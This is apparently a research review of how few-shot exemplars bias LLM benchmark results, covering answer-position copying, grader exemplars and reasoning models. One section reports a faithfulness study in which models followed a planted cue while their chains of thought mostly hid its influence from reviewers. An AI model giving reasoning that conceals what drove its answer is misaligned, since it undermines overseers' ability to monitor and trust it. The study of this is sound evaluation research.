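The averages also differ by kind of model, although Nowak and colleagues don't make this comparison. The seven reasoning models averaged between 66.7% and 95.4%, the five instruction-tuned models between 44.4% and 56.6%, and the one base model, Ministral-3-8B, 40.3%. Reasoning models may be better at noticing a pattern and working out what it implies.

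The paper reports inconsistent scores for the models when the answers are in their original, random order. The text gives about 25% for every model, but the original-order column in the results table ranges from 34.4% to 99.4%. That column is probably mislabelled, because the table's averages are only correct if it is one of the four moved positions and not a separate run. The formula also predicts 25% for the original order, since a model that copies a letter is right a quarter of the time when each letter is correct equally often.

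A high score on NonsenseQA doesn't necessarily show a fault. When a question is meaningless, the exemplars contain the only useful information in the prompt, and inferring from them that the answer is always C is reasonable. NonsenseQA shows that models can find and use the pattern when they have no other useful information, but not how much the pattern affects their answers to questions they can partly answer.

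### Dashes in place of letters

Nowak and colleagues propose a protocol that makes the pattern harder to use. Each option gets the same label, a dash. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step and finish by repeating the full text of its chosen option. A program extracts that final answer, and a small embedding model turns it and each option into lists of numbers. The option whose list is most similar to the answer's counts as the model's choice, so a slightly reworded answer still gets credit.

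With this protocol, GPT-OSS-20B's average on NonsenseQA fell from 95.4% to 54.0%, and Nemotron-Cascade's from 95.2% to 49.0%. Most of the other models ended up between 27% and 38%. When Nowak and colleagues tested each change separately, asking for the full text reduced the bias more than replacing the letters with dashes. Combining the two reduced it most.

The remaining bias probably comes from position. If the correct option is second in every example, a model can still pick the second item in a list marked with dashes. The protocol doesn't address this, which Nowak and colleagues list as a limitation.

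### Real questions with and without the pattern

The clearest evidence that exemplar answers affect real questions is in the appendix of *ABCD*. It uses CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question. The researchers moved the correct answers in the test questions through every position, once with the exemplars' answers moving too and once with the exemplars unchanged. The two experiments therefore differ only in whether the exemplars pointed to the right position. The averages also include one run in the original order.

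| Model | Kind | Letters, exemplars moved | Letters, exemplars unchanged | Dashes, exemplars moved | Dashes, exemplars unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 | reasoning | 64.2% | 44.7% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | reasoning | 84.8% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | reasoning | 82.7% | 73.7% | 72.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | reasoning | 86.3% | 83.6% | 84.6% | 84.4% |
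| Gemma-3-27B | instruction-tuned | 82.5% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 81.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | base | 67.5% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 62.8% |

When the answer options were labeled with letters, all 13 models scored higher if the exemplars pointed to the right position. The gains ranged from 1 point to almost 20, and the biggest were among the reasoning models. When the options were marked with dashes and the answers were given as full text, the gains nearly disappeared for the models in the table.

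The size of the gain depends on more than how many questions a model gets wrong. Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-14B had about equal room to improve, and although Nemotron-3-Nano had only somewhat more, it was affected far more strongly than either. A model that readily copies patterns on nonsense questions doesn't always do so on real ones.

The bias can also make a model look reliable. Nowak and colleagues measured how often each model gave the same answer when the options changed order. Under the letter protocol, a model that always follows the exemplars to the right answer gives consistent answers, so the bias raises its score. On CommonsenseQA, the average consistency score with letters fell from 0.784 to 0.760 when the exemplars were kept fixed, while the score with dashes barely changed, from 0.774 to 0.776.

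### GPQA and MMLU-Pro

On GPQA, Nowak and colleagues moved the correct answer only in the test questions and kept the original exemplars. The results show how much a model's score depends on the answer's position with one fixed set of exemplars, but not how much the effect would grow if the exemplars' correct answers were mostly in one position. The percentages fit the number of questions in GPQA's Main set, not its Diamond set.

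| Model | Kind | Letters: average (lowest to highest) | Dashes: average (lowest to highest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | reasoning | 36.7% (30.6 to 42.9) | 34.8% (33.9 to 37.1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | reasoning | 45.6% (43.1 to 47.8) | 36.7% (33.0 to 39.5) |
| Qwen3-14B | reasoning | 38.3% (37.1 to 40.6) | 42.2% (39.3 to 44.2) |
| Phi-4 | instruction-tuned | 35.5% (31.7 to 42.4) | 33.8% (31.0 to 36.4) |
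| Gemma-3-12B | instruction-tuned | 32.9% (29.5 to 37.5) | 33.7% (32.8 to 35.5) |

Moving the answers changed Nemotron-3-Nano's score by 12 points when it answered with letters and by 3 when it answered in full text. The dash protocol reduced the variance between positions for nine of the 13 models and roughly halved it on average (geometric mean across all 13).

This is weaker evidence than it seems because each variance comes from only five runs. Even if the true variances were equal, the ratio would fall between about 0.1 and 10 in 95% of cases, and only two of the 13 models fall outside that range. The average over all the models is about two standard errors below what chance would give, so the protocol probably helps on GPQA, but by an uncertain amount.

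The scores are also suspiciously low for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 averaged 25.3% with letters, about the same as guessing. It may not have had room to reason at its usual length, or the program may have failed to extract many of its answers. Either way, a reasoning model in ordinary use would know more of the answers, leaving fewer questions that a pattern in the examples could decide.

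MMLU-Pro, an academic test with ten options per question, gave a different result. The correct answers in the exemplars moved to the same position as those in the test questions, so copying that position should have raised scores. But many models did best with the options in their original order. Phi-4 scored 58.5% in that order and averaged 43.2% over all the runs. Under the dash protocol, its score fell similarly, from 52.8% to 39.6%. Nowak and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on the original positions of the answers. Copying the exemplars can't explain these losses, because it would have led to the right answer. Overall, the dash protocol had almost no effect on variance on MMLU-Pro, lowering it for seven models and raising it for six.

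The dash protocol takes little extra computation. For Gemma-3-12B on CommonsenseQA, a full run took 37.4 seconds, compared with 36.3 without it. The drop in accuracy is more of a concern. The 13 models lost about 1 point on average on GPQA and 3.6 on MMLU-Pro, but GPT-OSS-20B lost 9 and 12. The exemplars on GPQA didn't move with the answers, so the drop there can't come from losing an unfair advantage of that kind. Some models may just be worse at repeating a long option exactly than at naming a letter. Matching by similarity could also go wrong on science questions whose options differ by a single digit or sign, if the model rewords its answer.

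### Cues in the exemplars that override a known answer

On NonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA, exemplars filled gaps in a model's knowledge. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested whether exemplars can also change an answer a model would otherwise give, using MMLU, where the models answered most questions correctly.

Each prompt began with easy solved questions that had a black square next to the correct option. The test question also had a square, next to an option that could be wrong. Chua and Evans counted how often a model switched to the marked option after originally choosing a different one. To estimate how often answers change for no particular reason, they also added the harmless phrase "Please answer this question:".

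| Model | Kind | Switched to the marked option | Switched after the harmless phrase | Switches in which the reasoning admitted the square's influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 12.9% | 1.3% | 25.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 21.6% | 1.4% | 35.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | reasoning | 15.8% | 4.0% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | instruction-tuned | 20.4% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
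| GPT-4o | instruction-tuned | 15.2% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | instruction-tuned | 43.5% | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The squares changed far more answers than the harmless phrase did. Most of these changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, since the models usually started with the right answer. Reasoning models were not clearly more resistant than instruction-tuned ones. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer less often than DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model, but the Gemini reasoning model changed its answer more often than its ordinary counterpart (21.6% against 15.1%).

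Reasoning models were much more likely to acknowledge the square's influence. In one case, the Gemini model wrote that its calculation showed (A) but that it needed to choose the marked option. Still, all three reasoning models failed to mention the square's influence in most of the answers it changed. An evaluator who looks for exemplar bias by reading the chains of thought would therefore miss most of it.

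A black square is a stronger cue than a run of As because it also marks one option on the test question. For a second cue, Chua and Evans included the test question among the examples with a wrong answer, and warned that some labels might be wrong. The reasoning models switched to that wrong answer 9.5% to 21.8% of the time.

Neither experiment used GPQA. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU questions, but it put the cues in the test question and used no exemplars. One cue, which moved a particular wrong option to position A, changed a model's answer to that option in only 186 of 5,976 cases (3.1%), about as often as answers changed after Chua and Evans's harmless phrase. Five written cues, such as a claim that a professor had chosen the wrong option, changed the answer to the wrong option in 34% of cases. Position A by itself has little effect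 on these models' answers. Whether exemplars that always answer A would increase that effect on GPQA remains untested.

Tests with misleading exemplars also have a scoring problem. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes a cue in which every exemplar has a wrong answer. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) found that a Gemma and a Llama model given prompts like this, or prompts with the squares, often answered all the exemplars again before reaching the test question. The scoring program read only the first line, so it scored the answer to the first exemplar. For the original Llama model, the result for the squares was 0.065 if these lists counted as no answer and 0.539 if the researchers dropped the ones that never reached the test question. An error in answer extraction can therefore look like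 a model copying its exemplars.

### Exemplars given to a model that grades

Some evaluators use a second model to judge whether an answer matches the reference, and they often give this grader examples too. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the balance of Yes and No verdicts in those examples affects the grades. Their grader, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compared short answers about videos with reference answers and chose "Yes" or "No", whichever had the higher probability. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the grader's four examples. Two people also graded 200 answers from each of two datasets, and a third model settled their disagreements.

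| Verdicts in the four exemplars | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Yes, three No | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two Yes, two No (two different sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three Yes, one No | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human graders | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Exemplars with mostly Yes verdicts raised the grader's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but exemplars with mostly No verdicts didn't lower it. On NExT-QA, the grader disagreed with the human verdict on 63 of the 200 answers after the mostly-No exemplars and on 73 after the mostly-Yes ones. With mostly-No exemplars, 33 errors were wrong acceptances and 30 were wrong rejections, so they nearly canceled out. With mostly-Yes exemplars, 66 were wrong acceptances and 7 were wrong rejections, which would have raised a benchmark score from this grader by almost 30 points without any answer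 getting better.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the grader is already biased towards Yes, so extra Yes exemplars strengthen the bias while extra No exemplars only cancel it. Their figures give little support to this idea, since with balanced exemplars the grader accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the human graders did. They didn't record the probabilities of the two verdicts, which would have tested the idea directly.

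The study tested only one mostly-Yes set and one mostly-No set, and the mostly-Yes set also had a different mix of question types. The jump in acceptance rate is probably too big for that mix to explain, because the grader's rate varied by only about 9 points between question types. But the evidence that a mostly-No set doesn't lower the rate comes from a single set, and one with four No verdicts might have lowered it.

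## Why do worked examples mislead some reasoning models and help others?

In one study, worked examples lowered the score of every reasoning model tested, while in another they usually raised scores. This difference probably comes mostly from how well the models performed without examples. A model that already reasons well can lose accuracy, because the examples give it something to copy and take up room it needs for thinking. A model can gain a lot if a poor prompt or setting was keeping it from reasoning properly.

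### DeepSeek's advice

Both sides of the dispute start from a remark by DeepSeek, the Chinese company that makes the reasoning model R1. In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company writes that the model is sensitive to prompts and that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance". It advises users to describe the problem directly and state the output format they want.

DeepSeek gives no figures for this. It says only, in an appendix on its test set-up, that the reasoning in few-shot prompts "may hurt" R1. It therefore removed the exemplars that normally appear in the prompts for MMLU-Pro and two Chinese-language tests, C-Eval and CLUEWSC. It kept three exemplars on DROP, a reading test, where R1 scored 92.2 and OpenAI's o1 scored 90.2. Exemplars clearly didn't ruin R1's performance on DROP, but without a zero-shot score there's no way to know whether they lowered its score.

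R1's training may explain the advice. DeepSeek trained a predecessor, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, and each training prompt was a fixed instruction followed by one question. The model earned rewards for solving that question, so it got no practice in using other solved problems. R1's solutions are also much longer than ordinary exemplars, averaging 8,793 thinking tokens on a set of 2024 math competition problems. If R1 imitated short exemplars even partly, it would think less than a hard problem needs.

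### Exemplars written by R1

If short exemplars are the trouble, long and expert ones should do better. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this with exemplars that contained R1's own reasoning. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who wrote invalid exemplars in 2022.)

The worked examples came from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of 114,000 problems in math, science, coding and puzzles. For each test question, a program searched the collection for the most similar problems and added up to three of them, with their solutions, to the prompt. The baseline was the question without examples.

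The researchers tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and two distilled versions of R1 with 7 and 32 billion. DeepSeek made the distilled versions by fine-tuning smaller open models on 800,000 samples of R1's output. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond and the 2025 AIME, a high school math contest with 30 problems.

| Test | Fall with one exemplar | Fall with three exemplars |
| --- | --- | --- |
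| AIME 2025 | 6 to 16 points (2 to 5 problems) | up to 35 points (about 10 problems) |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 to 5 points (2 to 10 questions) | 4 to 8 points (8 to 16 questions) |

All five models scored lower on both tests when they saw exemplars, and lower still when they saw more of them.

Wang and colleagues find the result most surprising for the distilled models, which had been trained on R1's solutions and were now given more of them as exemplars. If in-context learning works like brief training, the exemplars should have acted like a little more of the same training. One difference is that a model answering a new question can copy from an exemplar in its prompt but can't look back at its training data.

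### Writing the reasoning and drawing the answer

To locate the damage, Wang and colleagues split the model's work into two stages. Let *x* be the question, *D* the exemplars, *z* the reasoning that the model writes (its trace) and *y* its final answer. Then

p(*y*, *z* | *x*, *D*) = p(*z* | *x*, *D*) · p(*y* | *x*, *z*, *D*).

The factor p(*z* | *x*, *D*) is the probability that the model writes this trace, and p(*y* | *x*, *z*, *D*) is the probability that it then gives this answer. Both depend on the exemplars *D*, so exemplars can worsen the model's reasoning, and they can also lead it to the wrong answer after it has reasoned well.

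In a hypothetical case, a model reasons soundly on 50% of problems without worked examples in the prompt and on 40% with them. When its reasoning is sound, it gives the right answer 98% of the time without the examples and 90% of the time with them. If we ignore correct answers that follow unsound reasoning, it scores 0.50 × 0.98 = 49% without the examples and 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% with them.

Wang and colleagues read the models' outputs and described two kinds of failure. In what they call semantic misleading, the model treats the new question like the exemplar because they share words, and copies steps that don't apply. In strategy transfer failure, the exemplar contains a method that would help, but the model doesn't extract it or applies it wrongly.

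### The digits problem

The paper's main case of semantic misleading is an AIME problem about counting the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 exactly once and are divisible by 22. The exemplar also used the digits 1 to 8, but the task was to find two four-digit numbers with the smallest possible difference. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model reused this idea and concluded that the digits in the odd positions and those in the even positions must both add up to 18.

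Wang and colleagues mark this as inappropriate copying that ignores what divisibility by 22 requires, but a short independent calculation shows that the conclusion is correct. A number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums of its alternating digits differ by a multiple of 11. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference between the sums must be even. Any four of these digits add up to between 10 and 26, so the difference is at most 16. The only even multiple of 11 in that range is 0, so both sums are 18.

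The model may have reached a true statement for a bad reason, and could still have got the final answer wrong. Divisibility by 22 also requires an even last digit, so a model that forgot this would answer 4,608 instead of 2,304. But the copied step was correct, so the paper's leading example is poor evidence that copying does harm.

In a chemistry case in the appendix, the model made a real mistake. The exemplar and the question shared a phrase about arranging compounds in order. The exemplar ranked compounds with a simple rule, that reactions of a certain type go faster when the molecule is less crowded. The question was about benzene rings, where a group already on the ring affects where the next one attaches. The model also used a simple rule, that every group that makes the ring less reactive directs the next one to the "meta" position. Halogens such as chlorine are a well-known exception.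 This error may have come from the exemplar's style, but students make it without any exemplar, and a model could too.

### The chairs problem

The main case of strategy transfer failure is also from the AIME. Eight people choose seats in a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbor on both sides, and the solver has to count the possible sets of occupied chairs. The exemplar listed every adjacent pair, A–B, B–C and so on, to turn a rule about neighbors into a list of forbidden patterns. The same method would have worked here, with three occupied chairs in a row as the forbidden pattern, but the model took the rule to mean that no two people may sit side by side.

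The misreading changes the problem completely. The correct rule allows 2,907 arrangements. If no two people can be neighbors, only 9 are possible.

On one GPQA question, the model used only part of a method. It had to compare the chances that two planets pass in front of their stars, as seen from Earth. The chance is proportional to the star's radius divided by the size of the orbit, and by Kepler's law the orbit's size is proportional to *M*^(1/3) · *P*^(2/3), where *M* is the star's mass and *P* is the planet's orbital period. The periods differed by a factor of three and the masses by a factor of two, so the correct ratio is (9/2)^(1/3), or about 1.65. The exemplar had used Kepler's law to compare orbits, but the model reduced the calculation to "the chance is proportional to 1/*P*" and answered three.

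These cases show that a useful exemplar doesn't guarantee a good solution, but they can't show that the exemplar caused the error, because a model can also misread a seating rule or skip a step on its own. Better evidence would be a count of the questions a model reliably solves without exemplars but gets wrong with them, and how often the wrong solutions repeat the exemplar's steps.

### Taking the exemplars away before the answer

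Because the model reasons and answers in separate stages, one possible fix is to remove the exemplar before it answers. Wang and colleagues kept one exemplar in the prompt while the model wrote its trace *z* and stopped the model when the thinking ended. They then removed the exemplar and had the model answer from the question *x* and the trace alone, which replaces p(*y* | *x*, *z*, *D*) with p(*y* | *x*, *z*).

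On Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, this two-step method beat ordinary one-shot prompting on both tests but scored lower than prompting without exemplars. We would expect this if much of the damage is in the trace. In the invented example, the method would raise the score from 36% to 0.40 × 0.98 = 39%, still well below 49%.

Their full method, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), also keeps the exemplar's solution away from the model while it writes its own reasoning. It has three steps:

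- The model compares the exemplar's question with the new one and lists similarities and differences, without solving anything.
- It reads the exemplar's solution alongside this comparison and writes down only the strategies likely to carry over.
- It solves the new question with those notes in the prompt, but without the exemplar's solution.

A longer version, I2S+, then has the model look for one possible problem in its reasoning, check it and revise, repeating this process up to three times. The table compares both versions with a vote over 32 independent answers generated without exemplars. This vote takes roughly as many model calls as I2S+.

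| Model | Test | No exemplars | I2S | I2S+ | Vote over 32 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2025 | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA Diamond | 51.3% | 53.3% | 55.2% | 55.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GPQA Diamond | 59.5% | 59.6% | 63.0% | 60.3% |
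| Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA Diamond | 39.0% | 40.3% | 42.4% | 41.9% |

Both versions beat prompting with the question alone in every comparison, so exemplars don't have to hurt reasoning models. It's much less clear that the exemplars produced the gain. The vote, which used no exemplars, did slightly better than I2S+ on the AIME for all three models and about as well on GPQA for two of them. I2S+ had a noticeable advantage only with the 14-billion-parameter model on GPQA, where it led by 2.7 points, or about five questions. Most of the improvement could come from the extra computation. Plain I2S beat a vote over only three answers by 1 to 3 points on the AIME and by 0.2 or less on GPQA.

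The paper's introduction reports that I2S+ improved the 7-billion-parameter model by 12.0 points on the AIME and 4.8 on GPQA, but the results in the table above give gains of 9.3 and 3.9. The largest gain from I2S was 14 points on the AIME, for GPT-4.1, an instruction-tuned model. The OpenAI reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points on the AIME and 1.7 on GPQA.

### How solid are the losses?

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a 6-point drop with one exemplar is about two problems. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, so each score covers 150 attempts. Even if a model had a 50% chance of solving every problem, the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. In practice it's smaller, because models always solve some problems and never solve others. The smallest losses could therefore be noise, but losses of 16 or 35 points could not. All five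 models lost accuracy on both tests, which would be very unlikely by chance, though their results aren't independent because they answered the same questions.

Part of the loss may occur because the exemplars leave too little room for the reply. The models had a context of up to 32,000 tokens, which normally has to hold both the prompt and the reply. For the AIME, an exemplar's trace averaged 6,142 tokens and its written-up answer another 751. Three exemplars would take up about 20,700 tokens, leaving around 11,000 for the question, the thinking and the answer. R1 used more than 18,000 thinking tokens on the hardest 2024 competition problems. The GPQA exemplars were about half as long, so three would leave some 22,000 tokens, which is consistent with the smaller losses on GPQA. But scores still fell with a single AIME exemplar, which leaves about 25,000 tokens, enough for most problems. Counting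 the replies that reached the token limit would help show how much this matters.

Copying and prompt length should affect scores differently. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) separates the two effects in small vision-language models on classification tasks. It reports that in three models whose outputs stayed well formed, the first exemplar caused 86% to 100% of the total drop in scores, which the paper attributes to copying. Two other models' scores barely dropped with the first exemplar, then fell steadily as the prompt grew and their outputs became malformed. The AIME results look like a mixture of both effects, because one exemplar clearly lowered scores and three lowered them much more.

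The way Wang and colleagues chose exemplars also matters, because retrieval by similarity finds problems that share words and notation with the question, and this overlap creates the conditions for semantic misleading. Vals AI's fixed GPQA exemplars, by contrast, made no detectable difference to o3-mini's score. Wang and colleagues didn't test a fixed set or randomly chosen R1 solutions, so they can't tell how much of the harm comes from exemplars in general and how much from their similarity to the question.

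Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, come closer to such a comparison, though they tested small instruction-tuned models, not dedicated reasoning models. On 200 MATH questions, they compared a step-by-step instruction with prompts that contained three worked solutions. These were correct solutions that the model had written itself, chosen either at random or by similarity to the question.

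| Model | Instruction only | Three random solutions | Three similar solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-8B | 87.5% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.2% | 79.8% | not reported |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 67.7% | 77.9% | 74.1% |

Ministral lost another 42 points with similar solutions compared with random ones. Copying could explain this drop, but the two sets differed in more than similarity. The pool for the similar solutions left out questions that the model always solved, so it contained harder problems, probably with longer solutions. Zhang and colleagues suspect length, and another of their tests found that long contexts can cancel the benefit of useful content.

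Gemma gained about 10 points from random solutions, and here too the cause may have little to do with reasoning. Gemma often failed to put its final answer in a box, as the prompt required. Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts that the models had improved automatically, and much of Gemma's gain from those came from following the format more closely. Those gains shrank substantially when a language model extracted the answers instead. Worked solutions that end in a box could help in the same way.

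### The study that found the opposite

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, checked DeepSeek's warning and reached the opposite conclusion. They tested five distilled versions of R1 and two community-built reasoning models on six math tests. Each model saw the question alone, with "Let's think step by step", or after five examples.

The paper reports that the two CoT prompts improved accuracy in 72% of cases, or 61 of the 84 comparisons with the bare question. Five exemplars raised the score in 33 of 42 comparisons, and the step-by-step sentence did so in 28 of 42. Some of the gains look enormous because the paper gives them as relative changes. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model improved by 392.5% on the 2024 AIME with five exemplars, going from 2 correct problems to 10.

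The scores without exemplars are the weak point. DeepSeek published its own results for the same distilled models on the same 30 problems.

| Distilled R1 model | Ge and colleagues, question alone | Ge and colleagues, one exemplar | Ge and colleagues, five exemplars | DeepSeek's own score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 3.3% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 28.9% |
| 7B | 6.7% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 55.5% |
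| 8B (based on Llama) | 36.7% | not reported | 23.3% | 50.4% |
| 14B | 6.7% | 36.7% | 33.0% | 69.7% |
| 32B | 10.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 72.6% |

Ge and colleagues' scores were all below DeepSeek's scores for the same models, whatever the prompt. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 3 of the 30 problems when given only the question, while DeepSeek's figure corresponds to about 22. The smallest model got 5.7% of the school math problems in GSM8K right, though DeepSeek measured 83.9% for it on the much harder MATH-500. The models were clearly not working normally in these tests, and adding examples partly fixed the problem.

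### Settings that could explain the conflict

The appendix of Ge and colleagues lists three settings that could have caused the low baselines.

The prompt was plain text, with "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" after it. DeepSeek trained R1 to respond in a conversation and begin each reply with a marked section for thinking. Given this plain-text prompt, a distilled model may behave more like a base model and just supply an answer. In line with this, many replies to the bare question on MATH contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking.

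The Llama-based model's results support this explanation. Its prompts used the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", which are closer to a conversation. It had by far the best AIME score from the question alone, and it was the only distilled model that exemplars usually hurt, lowering its scores on four of the six tests. On GSM8K its score fell from 78.2% to 69.1%. This largely fits what Wang and colleagues would predict, but the model also came from a different base model than the others, so the labels may not be the whole reason.

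Ge and colleagues also used greedy decoding, which DeepSeek warns makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more. DeepSeek tested its own models at a temperature of 0.6, with 64 attempts per AIME problem. In the study by Ge and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 838 reflections per AIME problem, which are phrases such as "Wait" followed by a second look. Replies were limited to 32,768 tokens, so that is at least one reflection every 39 tokens. The paper calls this overthinking and attributes it to training that made the models too sensitive to words like "Wait", but a model stuck repeating itself would produce the same count.

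Exemplars sharply reduced these reflections. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 414 to 2.6 per problem, and its score rose from 10.0% to 43.3%. On MATH, many of the correct solutions produced with exemplars had only about 100 tokens of thinking. The models were imitating short human solutions, just as base models match the length of their exemplars. Short solutions are much better than endless loops, but they may also be why the scores stayed below DeepSeek's, since hard contest problems need much longer reasoning.

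The third setting is a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply on the three easier tests, including GSM8K. A model that started to loop or checked its work at length would reach the limit before giving an answer, while a short solution in the style of the exemplars would fit easily. This short limit can't explain the AIME results, where the limit was 32,768 tokens, the same as DeepSeek allowed.

This doesn't prove that the settings caused the conflict, because nobody has rerun the study with a proper conversation format, some randomness in sampling and enough room for the model's output. But the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 42% on the 2025 AIME when Wang and colleagues gave it only the question, and 6.7% on the 2024 contest in the other study. A difference between the two years' problems can't plausibly explain that gap. Ge and colleagues have good evidence that exemplars or a short instruction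 can help a reasoning model that isn't reasoning properly, but little evidence about models that already are. In the Wharton study, the step-by-step instruction barely changed the average scores of such models.

The evidence that one exemplar works best is also weak. On the AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 17 problems with one exemplar, 12 with two, 9 with three and 13 with four or five. Each figure comes from a single run on 30 problems, and the drop and recovery suggest that chance or the choice of exemplars mattered as much as their number. Still, in both studies, adding more exemplars to the first usually didn't help.

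### OpenAI's o1-preview on medical questions

Evidence from a model in its normal form, with exemplars that don't come from R1, is consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on medical exams. Their earlier work had found that GPT-4 did better with exemplars similar to the question, especially when GPT-4 had written the reasoning in them. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 US medical exam questions, five exemplars significantly lowered o1-preview's accuracy over three runs. On the other medical tests, the effect was inconsistent and, on average, negative.

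The model already scored 96.0% on MedQA without exemplars, missing only about 51 questions, so its score could fall much further than it could rise. Improvement was still possible, since a vote over several runs raised its score on every test, but the exemplars didn't produce it. Nori and colleagues suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model, but they didn't test that explanation.

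### Tasks where the exemplars define the rule

Some tasks are defined only by their exemplars. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied nine sets of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from example inputs and outputs and apply it to a new input. They compared two prompts with the same exemplars, none of which showed any reasoning. One prompt asked the model to reason before answering, and the other, which they call direct answering, forbade reasoning.

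Direct answering beat reasoning first by an average of 5.1 percentage points across 16 models, and the gap widened with more exemplars on the two puzzle sets where their number could vary. Every prompt in the study contained exemplars, so the experiment tested the effect of reasoning between reading them and answering. Wang and colleagues misread the result when they cite it as evidence that the bare question beats few-shot CoT.

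Part of the problem is the distance that reasoning puts between the exemplars and the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, and accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. When they moved a model's reasoning in front of the exemplars, accuracy rose substantially, though not to the level of direct answering. The models were also worse at stating the rule than at applying a rule they had been given. On one set of made-up translations, they both found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, but answered correctly in 16.7% with CoT, so they must often have picked up the pattern without being able to describe it.

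Reasoning models did no better or worse here than ordinary models that answered directly, though they used about 40 times as many tokens. GSM8K and GPQA questions differ because each states its problem in full, and the examples add no rule that the model needs.

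## When is zero-shot prompting the better choice, and how can an evaluator check its examples for bias?

On tests like GSM8K and GPQA, zero-shot prompting is the better default for instruction-tuned and reasoning models, but it is often the wrong choice for base models. The prompt's wording and the scoring rule can still change the result.

### How evaluators gave up examples

Lambert says changes in training led evaluators to use zero-shot prompts. Once instruction tuning and then RLHF had produced models that could answer a question without examples, the 5-shot MMLU and 8-shot GSM8K prompts lost their main purpose. Evaluators kept using MMLU but switched to zero-shot prompts, which the model at first answered with a single letter. Later prompts asked it to write out some reasoning.

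In the Tülu 3 prompt for MMLU, written instructions replace the exemplars that used to demonstrate the answer format. The prompt instructs the model to reason concisely and end with a sentence in the form "Therefore, the answer is (ANSWER_LETTER)". The instruction about the last sentence appears both before and after the question.

In mid-2024 the number of exemplars still depended on the benchmark, mostly out of habit. Somani (2024), in an unfinished study, listed the usual numbers as none for the programming test HumanEval, three for DROP, four for MATH, five for MMLU, eight for a multilingual version of GSM8K and eleven for GSM8K. Somani recommended that evaluators test large models with no exemplars, or two at most, and keep using several for smaller ones.

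Lambert slightly overstates the shift when he writes that by early 2025 "everyone was using zero-shot prompting" and that few-shot prompts for post-trained models are now very rare. Vals AI's GPQA leaderboard from that spring still gave half its weight to a 5-shot score, and OpenAI kept three examples for DROP even when it tested o3.

### The reasons for leaving examples out

OpenAI preferred zero-shot chain-of-thought prompts with simple instructions for simple-evals, the small library it used to publish benchmark scores until July 2025. In the library's notes, it said these prompts better reflect "realistic usage". It described few-shot and role-playing prompts as "carryovers from evaluating base models" and from models that were worse at following instructions.

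A zero-shot GPQA prompt is only somewhat closer to ordinary chatbot use than a few-shot one. People who use a chatbot don't put five solved problems before their question, but they don't usually list four options and ask for the answer on a line of its own either. Developers who build a product on a model often do include examples. Realism is therefore a good argument for using zero-shot tests to measure what a chatbot user gets, but a weak one for using them to measure what a well-built application can do.

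A better argument for zero-shot prompting is that exemplars add arbitrary choices. An evaluator who takes five exemplars for GPQA Diamond from the 250 questions in the Main set that are not in Diamond can choose and order them in about 938 billion ways. The evaluator must also decide who should write the solutions and how long they should be, and the label "5-shot" covers every resulting prompt.

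Some of those prompts will be lopsided by accident. Five exemplars with four answer choices each have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible patterns of correct letters, and in 424 of them one letter is correct at least three times. An evaluator who assigns the correct letters at random will therefore get a lopsided prompt about 41% of the time.

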